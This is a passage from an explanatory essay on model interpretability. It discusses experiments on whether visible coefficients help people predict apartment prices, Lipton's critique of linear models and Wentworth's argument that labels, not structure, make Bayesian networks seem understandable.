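| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, close to the US median | Smaller corrections |
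| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Smaller corrections without the warning, no clear difference with it |

In the first two experiments, the result was similar for a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms. People with a model estimated its price less accurately than people without one, and those who saw the model's coefficients were the least accurate.

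Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose two explanations. People who are busy with coefficients may overlook odd features of the apartment, and people who have just worked out the model's high price may stay close to it. In the fourth experiment, nobody had to work out the model's price, but seeing the coefficients still made people worse at correcting it. This favours the first explanation, and so does the finding that a warning removed the effect. The third experiment also fits the first explanation, because people studied each apartment before the model could distract them.

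Understanding the model better did not make people follow it more closely on ordinary apartments either, although copying its predictions would have made them more accurate. The researchers found no significant difference between the two-feature model with visible coefficients and the eight-feature black box. They had planned the first experiment to detect differences of at least $50,000, so it could have missed smaller ones.

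The third experiment measured the same thing as *weight of advice*, the share of the distance that a person moves from their first estimate towards the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

If someone first guesses $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million, the weight is 0.5. Again there was no significant difference between the two models.

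The number of features may not matter much when the task is choosing between models. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) tested whether people could use explanations listing the most important features to tell which of two models was more accurate. The number of features had an estimated effect of 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.06.

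Readable models can still help people find mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the unusual apartments by reading their own model's coefficients and noticing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They point out that this would have been much harder with a black box. In the pneumonia study, the doctors likewise found the problem with asthma by examining the model. Someone with time to inspect a model can predict where it will fail, even though seeing the coefficients may hinder people who have to judge one case after another.

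The participants were members of the public, and the experiments covered one kind of model and one task. Doctors or data scientists might respond differently.

### Lipton's objection to linear models

Lipton argues that linear models are not always easier to understand than neural networks, because a linear model with very many features can be less transparent than a compact network. Linear models also often need heavily engineered features to match the accuracy of deep networks, which can work with data closer to their original form.

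Suppose a hospital's regression model uses engineered features computed from 48 hourly readings of a patient's heart rate. One feature might be the steepest rise over any six hours, divided by the average for the first day. The model gives this feature a single coefficient, but the feature depends on all 48 readings, and few people would know what a change of 0.1 in it means. The part of the distribution that involves the outcome has the ideal pairwise form if we count the engineered features as variables, but it may not factorise at all if we count the original readings.

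In an extreme case, a regression whose only feature is the output of a deep network has one coefficient and an intercept, but it would be absurd to call it simple. The same trick turned GPT-2 into a Markov chain. So counting variables is informative only if a reader can understand each one without first understanding another model.

A small network, on the other hand, can be easy to follow. Take two inputs a and b that are each 0 or 1, and two hidden units:

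h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), output = h₁ − 2h₂

The network outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. A reader can check all four cases by hand. The network has nine parameters (weights and intercepts), as many as the eight-feature apartment model.

But Lipton compares a large linear model with a small network. This shows that the type of model doesn't guarantee transparency, but not which type is easier to understand when both are large enough to do the same difficult task.

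### What the labels contribute

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) that even Bayesian networks seem clear mostly because of the names of their variables. Wentworth uses a well-known example from Pearl in which the season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on. Either can make the pavement wet, which makes it slippery.

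With four seasons and two values for every other variable, this network needs 17 numbers instead of 63. The variable names make the meaning of each number seem obvious, but the calculations don't use the names. Wentworth points out that the same graph could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect his sleep, and how his sleep affects his productivity the next day. If we replace the names with random strings, the model makes the same predictions but is much harder to understand.

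Without the names, a reader can still tell that one variable has no parents and that two others depend on it directly. But the reader can't tell rain from the sprinkler using the graph alone, because they have matching positions in it. Their probability tables might help if the reader knew which value stood for which season, but that would require labels too.

Wentworth takes interpretability to mean connecting a model's internal parts to things in the world. For example, a researcher might find a unit in a neural network that responds reliably to trees. The equivalent task for a Bayesian network is to ignore the label "tree" on a variable and work out from the model what the variable represents. Wentworth claims that we are no better at this for Bayesian networks than for deep networks. He even considers it an advantage that units in deep networks have no labels, because nobody can mistake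 a label for an understanding of what the unit does.

As with the renamed student network, the measure based on joint distributions cannot register any of this.

The apartment experiments suggest that labels matter more for recognising a model's mistakes than for predicting its output. All the features had clear names, whether the model used two or eight, so the names can't explain why people found the smaller model easier to predict. Someone could calculate 350,000x₁ + 1,000x₂ without knowing what x₁ and x₂ are. But they would have to know what the variables stand for to notice that one bedroom and three bathrooms is an odd combination.

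### Is the difference only one of degree?

In a reply published with Wentworth's post, one respondent accepts the point about labels but calls the title too strong, because a model with fewer unlabelled parameters is still easier to understand. A probabilistic model with 5 such parameters is clearly easier to understand than a deep network that needs 5,000 for the same problem, but nobody could understand either model if the numbers were a trillion and a quadrillion.

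It is unclear how often the difference would be that large. According to another reply, flexible probabilistic models generally need about as many parameters as deep networks. They need far fewer only if people already understand the process well enough to constrain the model, or the data are so noisy that a simple model captures all there is to learn.

Critics also object that the names in a hand-built network refer to things that can be measured separately. The season can come from a calendar, and the sprinkler's state from a sensor on its valve. Training a network only for accuracy doesn't require it to keep these variables separate. The network might learn to ignore the valve sensor whenever the pavement is dry, which could make it more accurate when the sensor breaks but would change what the "sprinkler" unit represents.

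This objection applies less to networks learned from data. Their observed variables keep the names they had in the data, as do the inputs to a deep network, but the latent variables have no names. Wentworth argues that a fair comparison has to use learned models, since nobody could build a probabilistic model by hand that does everything deep networks can do. He adds that even in large programs written by people, variables often stop matching their names, which is a common source of bugs.

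In the discussion of the post, he conceded that designing each part for a purpose people understand makes a probabilistic model more interpretable than a deep network for the same system. He considered this a difference of degree, and thought the main problem for both was finding out how their internal parts correspond to the world.

Part of the dispute is about what "interpretable" means. Suppose someone writes a tree detector that looks for green pixels. One critic called it interpretable because we can tell in advance that it will fail in autumn. Wentworth would not call it interpretable, because it doesn't reliably track trees and so "tree detector" is the wrong name for it. By the critic's standard, the apartment model is interpretable too, since its coefficients show where it will fail.

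Another objection is that a Bayesian network comes with a known method of calculation. Someone who uses one knows from the start how it combines evidence, whereas Mohammadpour and Franke had to run experiments to find out how their tiny transformers combined evidence from two child variables. If researchers discovered that a deep network was running a standard inference algorithm on a huge Bayesian network, they would have learned a great deal, even if none of the variables had names.

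Wentworth found this argument partly convincing. But he noted that a Bayesian network without its inference algorithm has much the same structure as a neural network, because in both each part depends directly on only some of the others. The advantage may also shrink as networks grow, because a large learned network would probably have a high treewidth and need an approximation such as the mean field method. People would still know the algorithm, but they would have to check how accurate its answers were.

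People can also read structure without names. In the student network with its variables renamed X₁ to X₅, a reader can see that X₅ depends directly only on X₃, and can ignore the others when predicting X₅ once X₃ is known. A programmer might recognise a standard calculation, such as a Fourier transform, in code whose variables have meaningless names, and replace it with a tested version. This helps people simplify a model or follow how it reaches a result. But without names they couldn't explain to an outsider that the pavement is wet because it rained, only that one numbered variable is high because another is.

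Names alone would not make a very large network understandable either. If a network had a billion variables, reading a short description of each one, at one minute per description and without a break, would take about 1,900 years.
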